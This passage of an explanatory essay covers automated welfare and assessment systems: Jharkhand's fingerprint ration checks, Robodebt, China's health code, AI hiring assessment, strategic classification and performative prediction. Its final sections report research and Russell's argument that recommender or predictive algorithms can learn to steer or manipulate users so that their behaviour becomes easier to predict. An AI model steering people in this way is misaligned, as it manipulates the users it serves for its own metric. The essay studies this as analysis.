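In July 2017 Jharkhand began using the new records to decide how much grain to send each dealer. It subtracted the stock the dealer should still have from what his customers were due, and sent the difference. The researchers call this reconciliation.

Suppose a shop's customers are entitled to 1,000 kilograms a month, and the dealer hands out 850 and sells the other 150 on the market. If his machine has been recording for two months, the record shows 300 kilograms in stock, so the state sends 700. If it has been recording for eleven months, the record shows 1,650 kilograms, and the state sends nothing. The dealer no longer has that grain, so his customers find the shop empty.

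By July the control areas had about two months of records and the early areas had eleven, so the experiment happened to test both situations. In the first month, the value of the rice and wheat the state sent fell by 19 percent in the control areas and 37 percent in the early ones. Families bore 22 percent of the cut in the control areas and 34 percent in the early areas, and the rest came from reduced leakage. The share of households that received nothing rose by 4.3 percentage points in the control areas and 13 points in the early ones.

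Turning these percentages into a number of people requires a guess about the districts outside the experiment. If those districts received machines as early as the early group, 13 percent of 12.32 million people plus 4.3 percent of 2.77 million gives about 1.7 million who newly went without. If they received them as late as the control group, 13 percent of 6.25 million plus 4.3 percent of 8.85 million gives about 1.2 million. Adding the 300,000 from the fingerprint check produces the published estimate that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access at some point. Many of them may have got their rations back after a month or two, but losing even one month's rations is hard on a family that depends on subsidised grain.

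The fingerprint check also could not show how much grain a person took home, only that the right person was in the shop. The machines recorded more grain than households said they had received. A family that refused to sign for its full ration could expect the shop to get less the following month, so it had a reason to scan a finger and take what the dealer offered.

Dealers and families both complained, and the state suspended reconciliation after four months. It tried again in August 2018.

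### "Pain without gain"

The economist Jean Drèze and his colleagues had surveyed 890 Jharkhand households in June 2017 and summed up the fingerprint requirement as "pain without gain". In a 2020 article for the website Ideas for India, Drèze, Khera and Somanchi welcomed the experiment's support for that conclusion, but objected to Muralidharan and colleagues telling newspapers and the public that leakage had fallen.

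Drèze and colleagues argue that reconciliation recovered some of the grain dealers had already kept but did nothing lasting about theft. Over the full four months in the early areas, families bore 49 percent of the cut in deliveries, and the effects had largely faded within three months. Drèze told The Wire that calling this a success was like "shooting at the tyres of a car" and then counting the lighter traffic as a bonus. He and his colleagues also point out that leakage in Jharkhand had fallen from above 80 percent in the early 2000s to about 20 percent before the machines arrived. The reforms behind that fall, such as computerised records, wider coverage and telling people what they were entitled to, also reduced exclusion.

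They describe a widow, Olasi, whose fingerprints are perhaps too rough for the scanner. Before reconciliation, the dealer gave her rice anyway, since he was not paying for it. Afterwards, any rice he gives her without a scan is deducted from his next delivery, so he will probably stop. The loose accounting that let dealers steal also let them make exceptions for people they knew.

In their reply, Muralidharan and colleagues agreed that the fingerprint check had brought no benefit by itself. They also accepted that they should have told the public which results came from the randomised experiment, since the state had introduced reconciliation everywhere at once. But they defended the evidence that reconciliation reduced leakage. Deliveries of rice and wheat, the two goods it covered, fell abruptly in the month it began, while deliveries of sugar, salt and kerosene did not. Dealers in the early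 areas had also expected reconciliation to hurt them. They estimated that the bribe a newcomer would have to pay for a dealer's licence in future would be 72 percent lower than dealers in the control areas did, though only about a third of dealers answered the question.

The reply attributes most of the harm to how the state managed the transition. The researchers used the random difference in the length of the records to estimate that leakage would have fallen by about three-quarters, with no loss to families, if the state had forgiven the old stocks and started every dealer at zero. Drèze and colleagues call this estimate very speculative.

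The imaginary shop helps show why a clean slate might work. In July the state would send the full 1,000 kilograms. The record would then show 150 left over, so in August the state would send 850, which is what the dealer usually hands out. His customers would get as much as before, and he would have nothing spare to sell. The size of the estimated benefit is less certain, because the estimate assumes that nine extra months with the machine affected families only through the recorded stock. Dealers may also have used those months to learn how to fool the machine.

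A clean slate would also do little for the households that were already getting nothing. Most of the grain that dealers failed to hand out was meant for real families who wanted it. If the state keeps that grain, leakage falls and the state saves money, but those families are no better off than when dealers sold it.

Evidence from Andhra Pradesh better supports the view that the transition was to blame. The same researchers had studied fingerprint smartcards there, which were used to pay pensions and wages on public works. The state introduced the cards over several years and let officials override them. Two years in, fewer than half of payments used the new check. Leakage fell, and the money went to workers and pensioners instead of back to the treasury. In surveys, 93 percent of respondents there viewed the reform favourably, against 44 percent in Jharkhand. The comparison is not clean,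 because Andhra Pradesh's programme paid cash and Jharkhand's sold grain, but it shows that a fingerprint check need not cut people off.

Muralidharan and colleagues attribute the difference to politics, because Andhra Pradesh set out to improve the service and Jharkhand set out to save money. If they are right, the harm was more than a planning mistake, and the same government might well make similar choices again. Drèze and colleagues made this point in their closing comment, *Balancing corruption and exclusion* (2020). They wrote that an adviser to the government may recommend more uses of Aadhaar on condition that officials pay more attention to beneficiaries, but someone advising the beneficiaries has to consider whether officials will do so. The two sides agree on most of the facts and disagree mainly about how much to trust the state.

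### Fallbacks that fail for different reasons

In *Integrating Biometric Authentication in India's Welfare Programs*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2022) recommend that governments safeguard against exclusion, including with fallbacks that work offline. They also recommend putting beneficiaries' experience ahead of savings, measuring that experience as it happens, adding questions about Aadhaar to national household surveys, and building trust with civil society.

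In theory, Jharkhand already had a fallback, the one-time password. But few ration-card holders had a phone number that was always available and correctly linked to their Aadhaar account. In Andhra Pradesh, by contrast, staff could take a fingerprint on paper, or a trusted local official could vouch for the person.

A second way to verify identity helps only if it works for the people who can't use the first. Suppose the fingerprint scanner fails for 50 customers in 1,000, and the password sent by phone fails for 10 percent of all customers. If the two failures were unrelated, 5 of the 50 would go home without food. But if the 50 are mostly elderly labourers with worn fingertips, and 80 percent of the 50 have no working phone number on file, 40 will. A state that tested each method separately would not notice the difference.

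In Jharkhand, invented households held so few ration cards that even a perfect check could not have saved much. The usual argument against an override, that it lets dealers cheat, was therefore weak there. The researchers also suggest matching the check to the type of fraud. Officials worried about invented households can verify each household once, or every few years. Scanning a finger at every purchase makes more sense where people may collect their rations at any shop, because each dealer needs to know what a customer has already bought elsewhere.

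They also recommend that a call centre regularly phone a random sample of beneficiaries to ask whether they received their grain. Such calls would have revealed the empty shops of July 2017 within weeks. Surveyors would still have to visit people without phones, who are among those most likely to have been cut off.

### Robodebt

Most families whom the fingerprint check cut off had a valid entitlement that they couldn't use. In Australia, between 2015 and 2019, the federal government combined two sets of records and produced debts that people did not owe. The scheme, known as Robodebt, aimed to recover supposed overpayments of benefits dating back to the 2010–11 financial year. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023.

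People on benefits reported their fortnightly earnings to the welfare agency, which set their payments accordingly. The scheme took each person's annual income from the tax office, spread it evenly over the year, and treated the difference between this average and the reported income as evidence of a debt, as the social policy scholar Peter Whiteford explained in ANU Reporter.

A student might live on a benefit with no earnings from July to December, then start a job in January that pays $2,000 a fortnight. The Australian tax year begins in July, so it contains 13 fortnights on benefit and 13 in work. She earns 13 × $2,000 = $26,000 for the year, an average of $1,000 a fortnight over 26 fortnights. She truthfully reported zero for each fortnight on benefit, but the average makes it look as if she hid $1,000 each time.

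Suppose the benefit is $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100. These rules are simpler than Australia's real ones. Someone who earns $1,000 a fortnight is entitled to $600 − 0.5 × $900 = $150, so the agency concludes that it overpaid her by $450 a fortnight. Over 13 fortnights, this becomes a debt of $5,850, although she owes nothing.

Averaging is accurate for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. It can also miss people who were overpaid. Under the same rules, a man on benefit all year who hides earnings of $200 in every other fortnight is overpaid by $50 each time, or $650 over the year. His average of $100 a fortnight is too low to reduce his benefit, so the agency finds no debt. The agency can't work out 26 separate payments from an annual total alone.

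Whiteford wrote in The Conversation that averaging in effect treated earnings as stable through the year, which they are unlikely to be for people without standard full-time hours, particularly students. In the preface reproduced by Tasmanian Times (2023), Holmes called averaging "patently unreliable" as a way of determining entitlement without other evidence. A mismatch between tax and benefit records can be a good reason for an official to look into a case, but the scheme wrongly treated it as enough to decide the case.

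None of this required machine learning. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) puts systems whose rules are written by people in a separate category, and notes that such rules can still go wrong when applied to real data. Dividing by 26 is easy, but an official also has to know which people's circumstances the calculation fits.

### Having to disprove a debt

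A government that says someone owes it money would normally have to prove it. Robodebt left recipients to prove what they had earned up to five years earlier. According to a passage of the Commission's report reproduced by Self-Employed Australia, they had been given no reason to expect this when they declared their income. The student could clear herself with old payslips, but if she had thrown them away and her employer had closed, she might have no way to prove that she had reported her income honestly.

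Robodebt raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to the trade publication Mortgage Business. The government's statement on the report, Albanese's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, gives the number of victims as more than 500,000. It quotes the Commission's finding that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal" and made many people feel like criminals. The Commission also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

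Some recipients appealed and won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says that numerous rulings by Australia's administrative appeals tribunal struck down income averaging, yet the scheme remained in place. The tribunal made these rulings at its first level, and the Commission later said that first-level decisions with wider implications should be published. The national ombudsman also questioned whether averaging was legal, and Whiteford warned about it in 2017. The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, the same month lawyers filed a class action.

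Among its 57 recommendations, the Commission said that when the government automates decisions, it should give people a clear path to a review, explain the process in plain language and let independent experts examine the rules. It also asked the government to consider giving a body the power to monitor and audit such systems. This would help outsiders find mistakes sooner, but several outsiders had already found the mistake in Robodebt and could not make the government stop. Two other recommendations address that problem more directly. The agency should generally not pursue a debt while someone is disputing it, and it should tell senior officials about tribunal cases that raise significant legal issues.

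### What Australia has paid back

In November 2020 the government agreed to repay $751 million it had unlawfully collected, plus $112 million in interest, according to a timeline in The Conversation. SBS reported that this settlement did not take account of what the Royal Commission later uncovered. Lawyers for the victims appealed in September 2024, and a year later the government agreed to pay another $475 million in compensation.

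The Federal Court approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The New Daily (2026) reported that about 125,000 people had registered for a share and that legal and administrative costs bring the total to $548.5 million. A notice from the Federal Court of Australia (2025) set out a plan to reserve $403.55 million of the compensation for claims, which would average about $3,200 per person.

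Information Age reports that the lawyers put the total won or refunded in both class actions at more than $2.4 billion. The repayments, the interest and the second settlement come to about $1.4 billion, so the larger figure probably includes debts that the government cancelled before anyone paid them. By either figure, a scheme meant to save money cost the government far more than it recovered. The people who paid debts they didn't owe went without that money for years, and some were already short of food.

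### China's health code

China's Covid health code restricted where people could go. The city of Hangzhou introduced it in February 2020, and other places soon followed. An app gave each person a green, yellow or red code, which guards checked at stations, shops and housing estates. In Hangzhou's first version, people with a green code could move freely, those with yellow had to isolate for up to a week, and those with red had to isolate for two weeks.

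In *Seeing Like a State, Enacting Like an Algorithm* (2022), the sociologist Chuncheng Liu found that local staff had to repair the system's three-colour classification. Suppose a cleaner works in a hospital that is treating an infected patient. Software that uses only her phone's location history may turn her code red, although she never went near the ward. A neighbourhood official who can confirm where she was can have the code changed. This lets her get home and makes the record more accurate by adding information the software didn't have.

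Officials can also use this power against people. In June 2022, officials in Zhengzhou turned the health codes of 1,317 bank depositors red. The depositors' savings were frozen, and some of them had been planning to protest. A station guard looking at one of their phones could not tell that the red code was unrelated to the person's health. The city later punished five officials.

People without smartphones couldn't show their health code, even if it was correct. In November 2020 China's central government told local authorities not to make the code the only way to get through a checkpoint.

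### Who could correct the mistake

Easier access to the Robodebt calculation would not have helped, because the calculation was wrong. A student who logged in to her file would have found the same invented $1,000 a fortnight. She needed someone to throw out the calculation, which a tribunal could do only in her case. The government could have thrown it out for everyone, but it had little reason to while the debts were bringing in money.

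In Jharkhand, the fingerprint check cut off people whose right to the grain was not in dispute. The dealer often knew who they were but had no official way to confirm it. Reconciliation then introduced an error into the state's records, which showed grain that was no longer in the shops. Families could not have corrected this error even with a right to see and amend their own data, like the one the Irish hospital patient used, because it was in the dealer's account.

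China's system allowed the quickest corrections of the three, because local staff could override a wrong colour while the person waited. It was also the easiest to abuse, because the power to override gives officials back some of the discretion that fixed rules take away.

One way to limit the danger is to record every override, with the official's name and the reason, and have someone outside the office check a random sample. The log would also help whoever runs the system find faults. If 300 of a month's 400 overrides in one district are for worn fingerprints, the state learns that the scanner is the problem without waiting for 300 people to appeal. Robodebt's managers could have learned something similar from their own staff, and the Commission recommended better ways for frontline workers to report what they see.

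## How people change when they believe a machine is judging them

People may answer interview questions differently when they know a machine will assess them. Many employers now use AI to score job applicants, and laws such as New York City's Local Law 144 require them to disclose it. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) found, across twelve studies with 13,342 participants, that people who expected an AI assessor stressed their analytical side and played down intuition and emotion.

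In one study, 513 people imagined applying to a fictional college. The researchers told half of them that an AI would assess how they approached an unspecified task, and told the other half that a person would. Everyone then rated statements such as "I would figure things out logically" from 1 to 7. Analytical statements like this one averaged 6.00 among those facing the AI and 5.59 among those facing a person. For statements about going by feeling, the averages were 4.20 and 4.82.

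On the analytical statements, the two groups' average scores differed by 0.44 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). If the scores follow a bell curve, a typical person facing the AI scored higher than about two-thirds of the people facing a human.

Participants in that study had nothing to gain. In another, 1,789 online workers competed for places in a research pool by ranking eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. The researchers added up the ranks of the analytical attributes, so totals could run from 10, if those four took the top places, to 26, if they took the bottom ones, with 18 an even mix. The median was 18 with a human assessor and 16 with an algorithm. This effect was small, equivalent to moving one analytical attribute up two places, but it appeared when people had a reason to care about the result.

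### Where the 27 percent comes from

A small shift can matter a lot to someone near a cutoff. Petrova (2026), in *Job seekers mask their emotions and act more analytical*, reported that more than a quarter of the people who met a strict cutoff under AI assessment would have missed it with a human. The paper's figure is 27 percent of all participants, not just of those who passed, so the effect is larger. If 54 people in 100 passed with the AI, for example, 27 of those 54 would have failed with a human.

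To get this figure, the researchers had people describe themselves twice, at least four days apart, with an AI or human assessor chosen at random each time. About 390 people got the AI once and a human once. The researchers then counted how many of them would meet a hypothetical employer's requirement, an analytical score above 6, with the AI but not with the human. They chose this cutoff themselves, though they found similar patterns with others.

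People also answer differently from one day to the next. Scores were 0.48 points higher on average with the AI, but the published statistics imply that individual changes had a standard deviation of about 1.2. If those changes followed a bell curve, about a third of people would have scored the same or lower with the AI. Some of the 27 percent therefore probably crossed the cutoff by chance, and other people would have passed only with the human. The 27 percent figure shows how sensitive a strict cutoff is, but it does not measure how many real hiring decisions would change.

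The same study included people who described themselves with no assessor. They averaged 5.42, compared with 5.60 for those with a human assessor and 5.85 for those with an AI assessor. People also change how they describe themselves for a human, so a human interview is not a neutral baseline.

### What people think the machine wants

Goergen and colleagues suspected that people were acting on a belief that AI values logic. To test this, they asked some participants to write down why their expectations about the algorithm might be wrong. This group had a median rank total of 20, the same as participants assessed by a human, while those who faced the algorithm without the writing exercise had a median of 18. In a second version, the researchers told participants it was a misjudgement to think that an algorithm couldn't process emotions, and asked them for a reason why it might focus on emotions.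 These participants presented themselves as slightly more intuitive than those facing a human.

This is good evidence that beliefs matter, but in the first version, 196 people dropped out of the group that had to write, compared with 27 and 28 in the other two groups, so those who stayed may have been different to begin with. The second version also came close to telling people which attributes to put first.

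Adding a human helped only partly. When the researchers said that AI would handle the first stages and a person would make the final decision, the median fell between the medians for the AI and the human. This makes sense, since an applicant has to get past the AI before the person sees her.

The change seems easy to reverse. People who were assessed by the AI first and by a human some days later described themselves as less analytical the second time. That looks more like a change in presentation than in values, which Nguyen calls value capture. But the researchers studied self-descriptions over a short period and didn't follow anyone into a job, so they can't say whether people who present themselves as analytical also work differently, or whether years of such assessments would change how people see themselves.

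Receiving a score may affect people more directly. Bauer and Gill (2023), in *Mirror Mirror on the Wall*, found that people who were shown badly mistaken algorithmic scores shifted their behaviour towards those scores. Someone who later checked the predictions could mistake the score's influence for accuracy.

### Guessing wrong

The assessment loses accuracy because applicants exaggerate by different amounts and in different directions. If they all exaggerated by the same amount, an employer could raise the cutoff and select the same people as before.

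Suppose a charity is hiring a counsellor and its software scores warmth from 1 to 7, with a cutoff of 5. Ana would score 6 if she answered naturally, and Ben would score 5.5. But Ana has read that software rewards logic, so she tones down the warmth in her answers and scores 4.8. The software scores both sets of answers correctly and selects Ben. An applicant who guesses correctly what the software rewards may gain at the employer's expense, but Ana's wrong guess leaves her without the job and the charity without its warmer applicant.

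In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) found people making such a mistake in paid work. They asked 208 people to write captions for 20 pictures and told each person that either ChatGPT or a graduate student would grade the captions. A caption among the top 30 percent for its picture earned a dollar. On average, captions written for ChatGPT were 251 characters long and took 85 seconds, while those written for a human were 229 characters long and took 94 seconds. People also pasted text into 20 percent of the captions for ChatGPT, compared with 10 percent of those for a human.

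Human graders and ChatGPT both gave higher marks to longer captions, although the researchers suggest that people expected human graders to prefer concise ones. An extra 100 characters was associated with about 1 more point out of 9 from a human and half a point from ChatGPT. When the researchers had every caption graded by both, ChatGPT gave higher average marks to the captions written for humans, and the humans gave slightly higher marks to those written for ChatGPT.

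At equal length, both kinds of grader preferred the captions written for a human. This comparison needs some care because people also changed the length of their captions, so the writers of two equally long captions may differ. But the result fits what people said about their motivation, as those with a human grader reported that a high score would make them happier, regardless of the money.

An employer may accept some loss of quality because grading everything with ChatGPT cost $11.67 and took a day of programming, while the human grading cost $6,480.

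### Telling applicants the criteria

Applicants who don't know what a system rewards may try anything they think might help. *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (2026) includes comments from interviewees and Reddit users who deliberately used keywords in AI interviews. The researchers paraphrased one Reddit user as calling it "less about being honest and more about hitting the right phrases". Many of these comments came from forums where people trade interview tips, so they don't show how common the practice is.

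*From Opacity to Transparency*, by Akshat Lakhiwal of the University of Georgia and his colleagues, describes an experiment in which job seekers recorded answers to standard interview questions. Those who expected an AI to evaluate them reported more stress and more deceptive embellishment. *Companies are screening job candidates with AI. Does it work?* (Melancon, 2026) reports that the commercial AI system scored people who exaggerated as highly as people who honestly described the same qualifications, while human evaluators generally gave the exaggerators lower scores.

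The researchers then told some applicants that the system analyzed facial expressions, the sentiment of their words and specific keywords, and that it rated qualities such as teamwork and work style. These applicants were as authentic as those who expected a human. Employers often keep their criteria secret to prevent gaming, but here secrecy encouraged it. The result may not hold outside an experiment, because participants had little time to exploit what they learned, while applicants who know the criteria for months can rehearse the right expression.

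Transparency also did not improve the scoring. When human evaluators could see the AI's scores, they gave less weight to their own judgement, even though those scores did not distinguish honest answers from deceptive ones. An employer who adds a human reviewer to catch exaggeration may need to hide the AI's score until the reviewer has reached a judgement.

*Artificial Intelligence can Recognize Whether a Job Applicant is Selling and/or Lying* (2026) reports that AI can use faces and head movements to detect when applicants are selling themselves or lying, and that it does so more accurately than human interviewers. The study relies on applicants' own reports of how much they exaggerated, which some may have understated. If employers start using such software, applicants will have a reason to control their faces as well as their words.

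In a field study with real applicants, *Revealing the influence of AI and its interfaces on job candidate* found that different AI interview interfaces could raise or lower both honest and deceptive self-promotion. So an employer can't assume that results from one AI interview design apply to another.

### Interviews for real jobs

Field experiments complicate the case against AI assessment. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, randomly assigned more than 3,000 applicants for technology jobs in the United States to different kinds of interview. Only 40 percent of those asked to record answers on their own did so, compared with 68 percent of those invited to a live video call. In a control group that only had to click a link to confirm their interest, 85 percent continued. Recorded interviews also deterred highly qualified applicants, and women completed them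 5 percentage points less often than men.

Telling applicants that AI rather than a person would judge the recording lowered completion by only 3 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Applicants seem to have objected more to talking to a screen than to the AI assessor. In a separate survey, people thought recorded interviews were less fair and expected more competition.

The AI scores were also better than the recruiters' scores at predicting who would have a new job or role a year later. With both scores in the same analysis, an AI score one standard deviation higher went with a 7-percentage-point higher chance, compared with 1 point for the recruiters' scores. This seriously challenges the idea that AI assessment is worse because people perform for it, since the AI scores may be more informative than a recruiter's even when applicants distort their answers.

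But the AI score alone explained only about 2 percent of the variation in who found a new job or role, and the evidence that it predicted this better than the recruiters did was statistically weak. The score may also predict this outcome partly because other employers apply the same standards, since more than 60 percent of Fortune 100 companies used the same interview platform. Settling the matter would require testing whether the scores predict less well for applicants who knew that AI would judge them than for those who did not.

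*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) describes an experiment with 70,000 job applicants in which either an AI voice agent or a human recruiter conducted the interview, and human recruiters made every hiring decision. The jobs were entry-level customer service roles in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025). Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12 percent more likely to get an offer. More of them started work and stayed, and those hired were no less productive. The AI's interviews were more consistent and drew out more information relevant to hiring. So people don't necessarily give less useful information when they talk to a machine, at least when they know that a person will decide.

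### Speaking so that a machine understands

Job applicants seldom learn whether they guessed correctly, but people who talk to a voice assistant find out immediately when it mishears them. In a 2021 experiment, the linguists Michelle Cohn and Georgia Zellou had 53 people follow scripted conversations with Amazon's Alexa and with a human voice. People spoke more slowly to Alexa than to the human voice, and with a higher and more varied pitch. They corrected misheard words in much the same way with both, so some of the adjustment is how people speak to any listener who has trouble understanding them.

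Some people have to repeat themselves to speech recognition software much more than others. Engineers measure its mistakes with the word error rate, which is the number of words the software gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number the person said. In a 2020 study, Allison Koenecke and colleagues at Stanford tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The average error rate was 35 percent for Black speakers and 19 percent for white speakers. The gap was just as large when both groups said identical phrases, so a Black speaker would have had to change her pronunciation rather than her choice of words to close it.

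Those systems date from 2019. Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, had an error rate of about 16 percent on recordings from the archive that supplied the Stanford test's Black speakers. That was close to the older systems' error rate for white speakers, although the two tests used different excerpts and scoring rules. Neither figure measures how well the assistants of late 2026 perform.

Even low error rates can leave some people with much more work than others. If software gets 2 percent of words wrong in one dialect and 4 percent in another, and the errors are independent, a ten-word request will contain at least one error 18 percent of the time in the first dialect (1 − 0.98¹⁰) and 34 percent of the time in the second.

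Being misheard by a voice assistant can also hurt people. In a 2023 experiment, Kimi Wenzel and colleagues had Black and white participants use an assistant that made either many errors or few. When it made many errors, Black participants felt more self-conscious and reported lower self-esteem, while white participants did not show the same pattern.

In 2024, Cohn and another group of colleagues asked speakers of African American English to imagine talking to a voice assistant, a friend or relative, and a stranger. The speakers talked more slowly and with a flatter pitch to the assistant, whereas the participants in 2021 had varied their pitch more for Alexa. How much their speech changed did not depend on how often they said such software misheard them. Some may therefore keep flattening their pitch for machines that would understand them anyway.

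## When a system profits from making people easier to predict

Job applicants who expect a machine to reward analytical answers give more of them. An employer who notices can change the test, and applicants can then adjust again. Computer scientists study this contest under the name strategic classification. A classifier is any rule that sorts people into groups, such as accepted and rejected. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models the contest as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule first. Contestant then changes his details if being accepted is worth the effort or expense. Jury wants to judge people as they were before they changed anything, so it needs a rule that still works after they have responded.

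"Strategic Classification" gives the example of a school that knows children from homes with many books tend to do well. If the school selected pupils by counting books, parents could fill an attic with unread ones. Keeping the rule secret is not a reliable defence, because rules leak, and outsiders can sometimes reconstruct them from the decisions they produce.

### Raising the bar

Suppose a college admits students by a test score, and a student needs a true score of 60 to cope with the course. Admission is worth 1 to every applicant. Coaching costs 0.1 for each point it adds to the score, and it teaches nothing else. Nobody will spend more than 1, so applicants will buy at most 10 points. If the bar is at 60, everyone with a true score of 50 or more gets in. The college therefore raises the bar to 70, and again admits exactly the students who can cope.

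But a qualified student at 62 now has to give up 0.8 to gain 8 points, most of what admission is worth to her. Another student at 62 works in the evenings and has to give up 0.2 for each point. He would need to give up 1.6, so he doesn't try, and the college wrongly rejects him.

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) measures this harm as the "social burden", the average cost a qualified person would have to pay to be accepted. Suppose there are 40 qualified students, one at each whole score from 60 to 99, and coaching costs 0.1 a point. The burden is zero when the bar is at 60. Raising the bar to 70 means ten of them need coaching, at a total cost of 0.1 × (10 + 9 + … + 1) = 5.5, or about 0.14 per qualified student. In a group that pays 0.2 a point, the burden is twice as high.

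Raising the bar doesn't necessarily increase the total spent on coaching. If there is also one unqualified student at each score from 50 to 59, those ten would have spent the same total of 5.5 to reach a bar of 60. The higher bar shifts the expense from students the college should reject to students it should accept.

Milli and colleagues proved that the same conflict arises for a broad class of costs. An institution can do better than it would by ignoring gaming only if it raises its threshold, which increases the social burden. Raising the threshold also widens the gap in burden between two groups if each point costs one group more, or if that group's qualified members start with lower scores.

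They found the second kind of disadvantage in a sample of 301,536 American credit scores. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs, so a lender who raises the cutoff score to deter gaming puts a heavier burden on creditworthy Black applicants. The scores and repayments were real, but the researchers had to assume how hard it is for someone to raise a score.

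The college example also assumes that spending raises applicants' scores without making them more qualified. A borrower who pays off a debt improves her credit score and also becomes a safer borrower, so some of what the model counts as a burden may be worth encouraging. Where the spending is wasted, Milli and colleagues suggest choosing a cutoff between the two extremes. With a cutoff of 65, the college would admit some unqualified students who can buy points cheaply, but the student who works in the evenings could get in by spending 0.6.

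Another option is to check what people submit. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) identifies audit risk as a tool missing from such models. Suppose the college gives half the applicants who reach the bar a thorough interview that reveals their true score. An unqualified applicant then has at best an even chance of admission, worth 0.5, and will not buy more than 5 points. The college can therefore lower the bar to 65 and still keep unqualified people out, and both students at 62 can reach it. The college pays for the interviews, but they would have to be easy for honest applicants to pass. Robodebt also checked what people had reported, and it left them to find five-year-old payslips.

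### Predictions that change people

A prediction can change people who aren't trying to influence it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that judges a borrower risky and charges her a high interest rate, which makes her more likely to default. The paper calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict.

*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts how economists worried about this long before machine learning. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that nobody could forecast the economy reliably, because people would act on a forecast and so change the result. But in 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that if the outcome changes continuously with the forecast, without sudden jumps, at least one forecast will come true even after people have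 read it.

Perdomo and colleagues brought the idea into machine learning by changing how to measure a model's error. Normally, engineers test a model on a fixed population. The performative risk instead tests it on the population that results from using it:

PR(θ) = E over z drawn from D(θ) of loss(z; θ)

Here θ stands for the model's settings, D(θ) for the population when that model is in use, z for one person's data, and the loss for the size of the error. E means the average. Because θ appears twice, engineers can reduce the risk in two ways. They can fit the predictions to people, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning, or change people so that they fit the predictions, which they call steering. If φ is the model in use now, the risk of a new model θ splits into two parts:

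PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first part is the new model's error on people as they are now. The part in brackets is the change in that error once people have responded to the new model.

A version of Perdomo and colleagues' coin-tossing example shows how a system can benefit from steering people. Suppose fans of cooking finish 70 percent of the cooking videos they start, and everyone else finishes 30 percent. The site promotes videos more heavily to people it expects to finish them. For every 10 points its prediction is above 50 percent, the actual completion rate rises by 2 points, and for every 10 points below, it falls by 2.

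A model trained on the old data predicts that fans will finish 70 percent of the time, but the promotion raises the true figure to 74. The site retrains the model to predict 74, and the true figure becomes 74.8. With further retraining, the prediction soon settles at 75 percent, where it matches the outcome. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable.

To measure error, we count finishing as 1 and stopping early as 0, and square the gap between each outcome and the prediction. The stable model has an average error of 0.1875. A model that predicts 83.3 percent has a lower error, about 0.1833, even though fans then finish only 76.7 percent of the time. Tested on the viewers as they were, the exaggerated prediction would have an error of 0.1944, so the model has learned their behaviour less accurately. But it pushes fans towards always finishing and everyone else towards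 never finishing, and people who nearly always do the same thing are easier to predict. This steering reduces the error by 0.0111, which is more than the 0.0069 added by the exaggeration.

Ordinary retraining does not find the exaggerating model, because each round treats the current viewers as fixed. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles on a stable model if people respond weakly enough and the loss function has the right shape, and that otherwise it may never settle. To find the exaggerating model, the site would have to compare models after people had responded to them. It could do this without intending to steer anyone, by testing several models on different groups of users and keeping the one with the best results.

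Good calibration does not rule out harm from steering. Predictions are calibrated if, for example, events given a 70 percent chance happen 70 percent of the time. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that predictions can be well calibrated on the outcomes they shape and still have the highest possible performative risk, which is their average error on those outcomes. Suppose a self-fulfilling forecast gives everyone a 50 percent chance of watching a video. Half of them watch, so the forecast is perfectly calibrated, but its average squared error is 0.25, the largest possible for a self-fulfilling forecast. A forecast that everyone will watch, or that nobody will, has no error. An engineer who cares only about error would choose one of those two, which would make everyone behave the same way.

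Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a measure of a company's power to steer people, called performative power. It is the greatest average change in people's data that the company could cause by changing its algorithm. In a simple economic model, a monopoly has the most performative power, and personalised predictions increase it. Two companies offering identical services have none, because people can switch. Real social networks are rarely so interchangeable, since someone who leaves may lose touch with friends.

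### The argument about recommender systems

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell applies this reasoning to the software that selects posts and videos on social media. He argues that an algorithm optimizing for clicks over the long term will learn to manipulate people so that their clicks become more predictable. If it can predict what someone will click, it can show her more of it. In his book *Human Compatible*, he adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be easier to predict. The algorithm would need no concept of politics, only data in which certain sequences of posts led to more clicks later. A 2021 forum post, *is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, calls Russell's claim bold and surprising and asks what evidence supports it.

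The argument depends on three assumptions: some preferences are easier to serve than others, recommendations can move people towards the easier ones, and training rewards the algorithm for later gains. The best-known simulations build in the first two assumptions and test the third.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) begins with a small test. A program has to guess two random numbers that each average zero, so the best guess for both is zero. However, if it guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first will be exactly zero in the next round. If both numbers have a variance of 1, always guessing zero for both produces an average squared error of 1 + 1 = 2 a round, while always guessing zero for the first and just above 0.5 for the second produces about 1.25.

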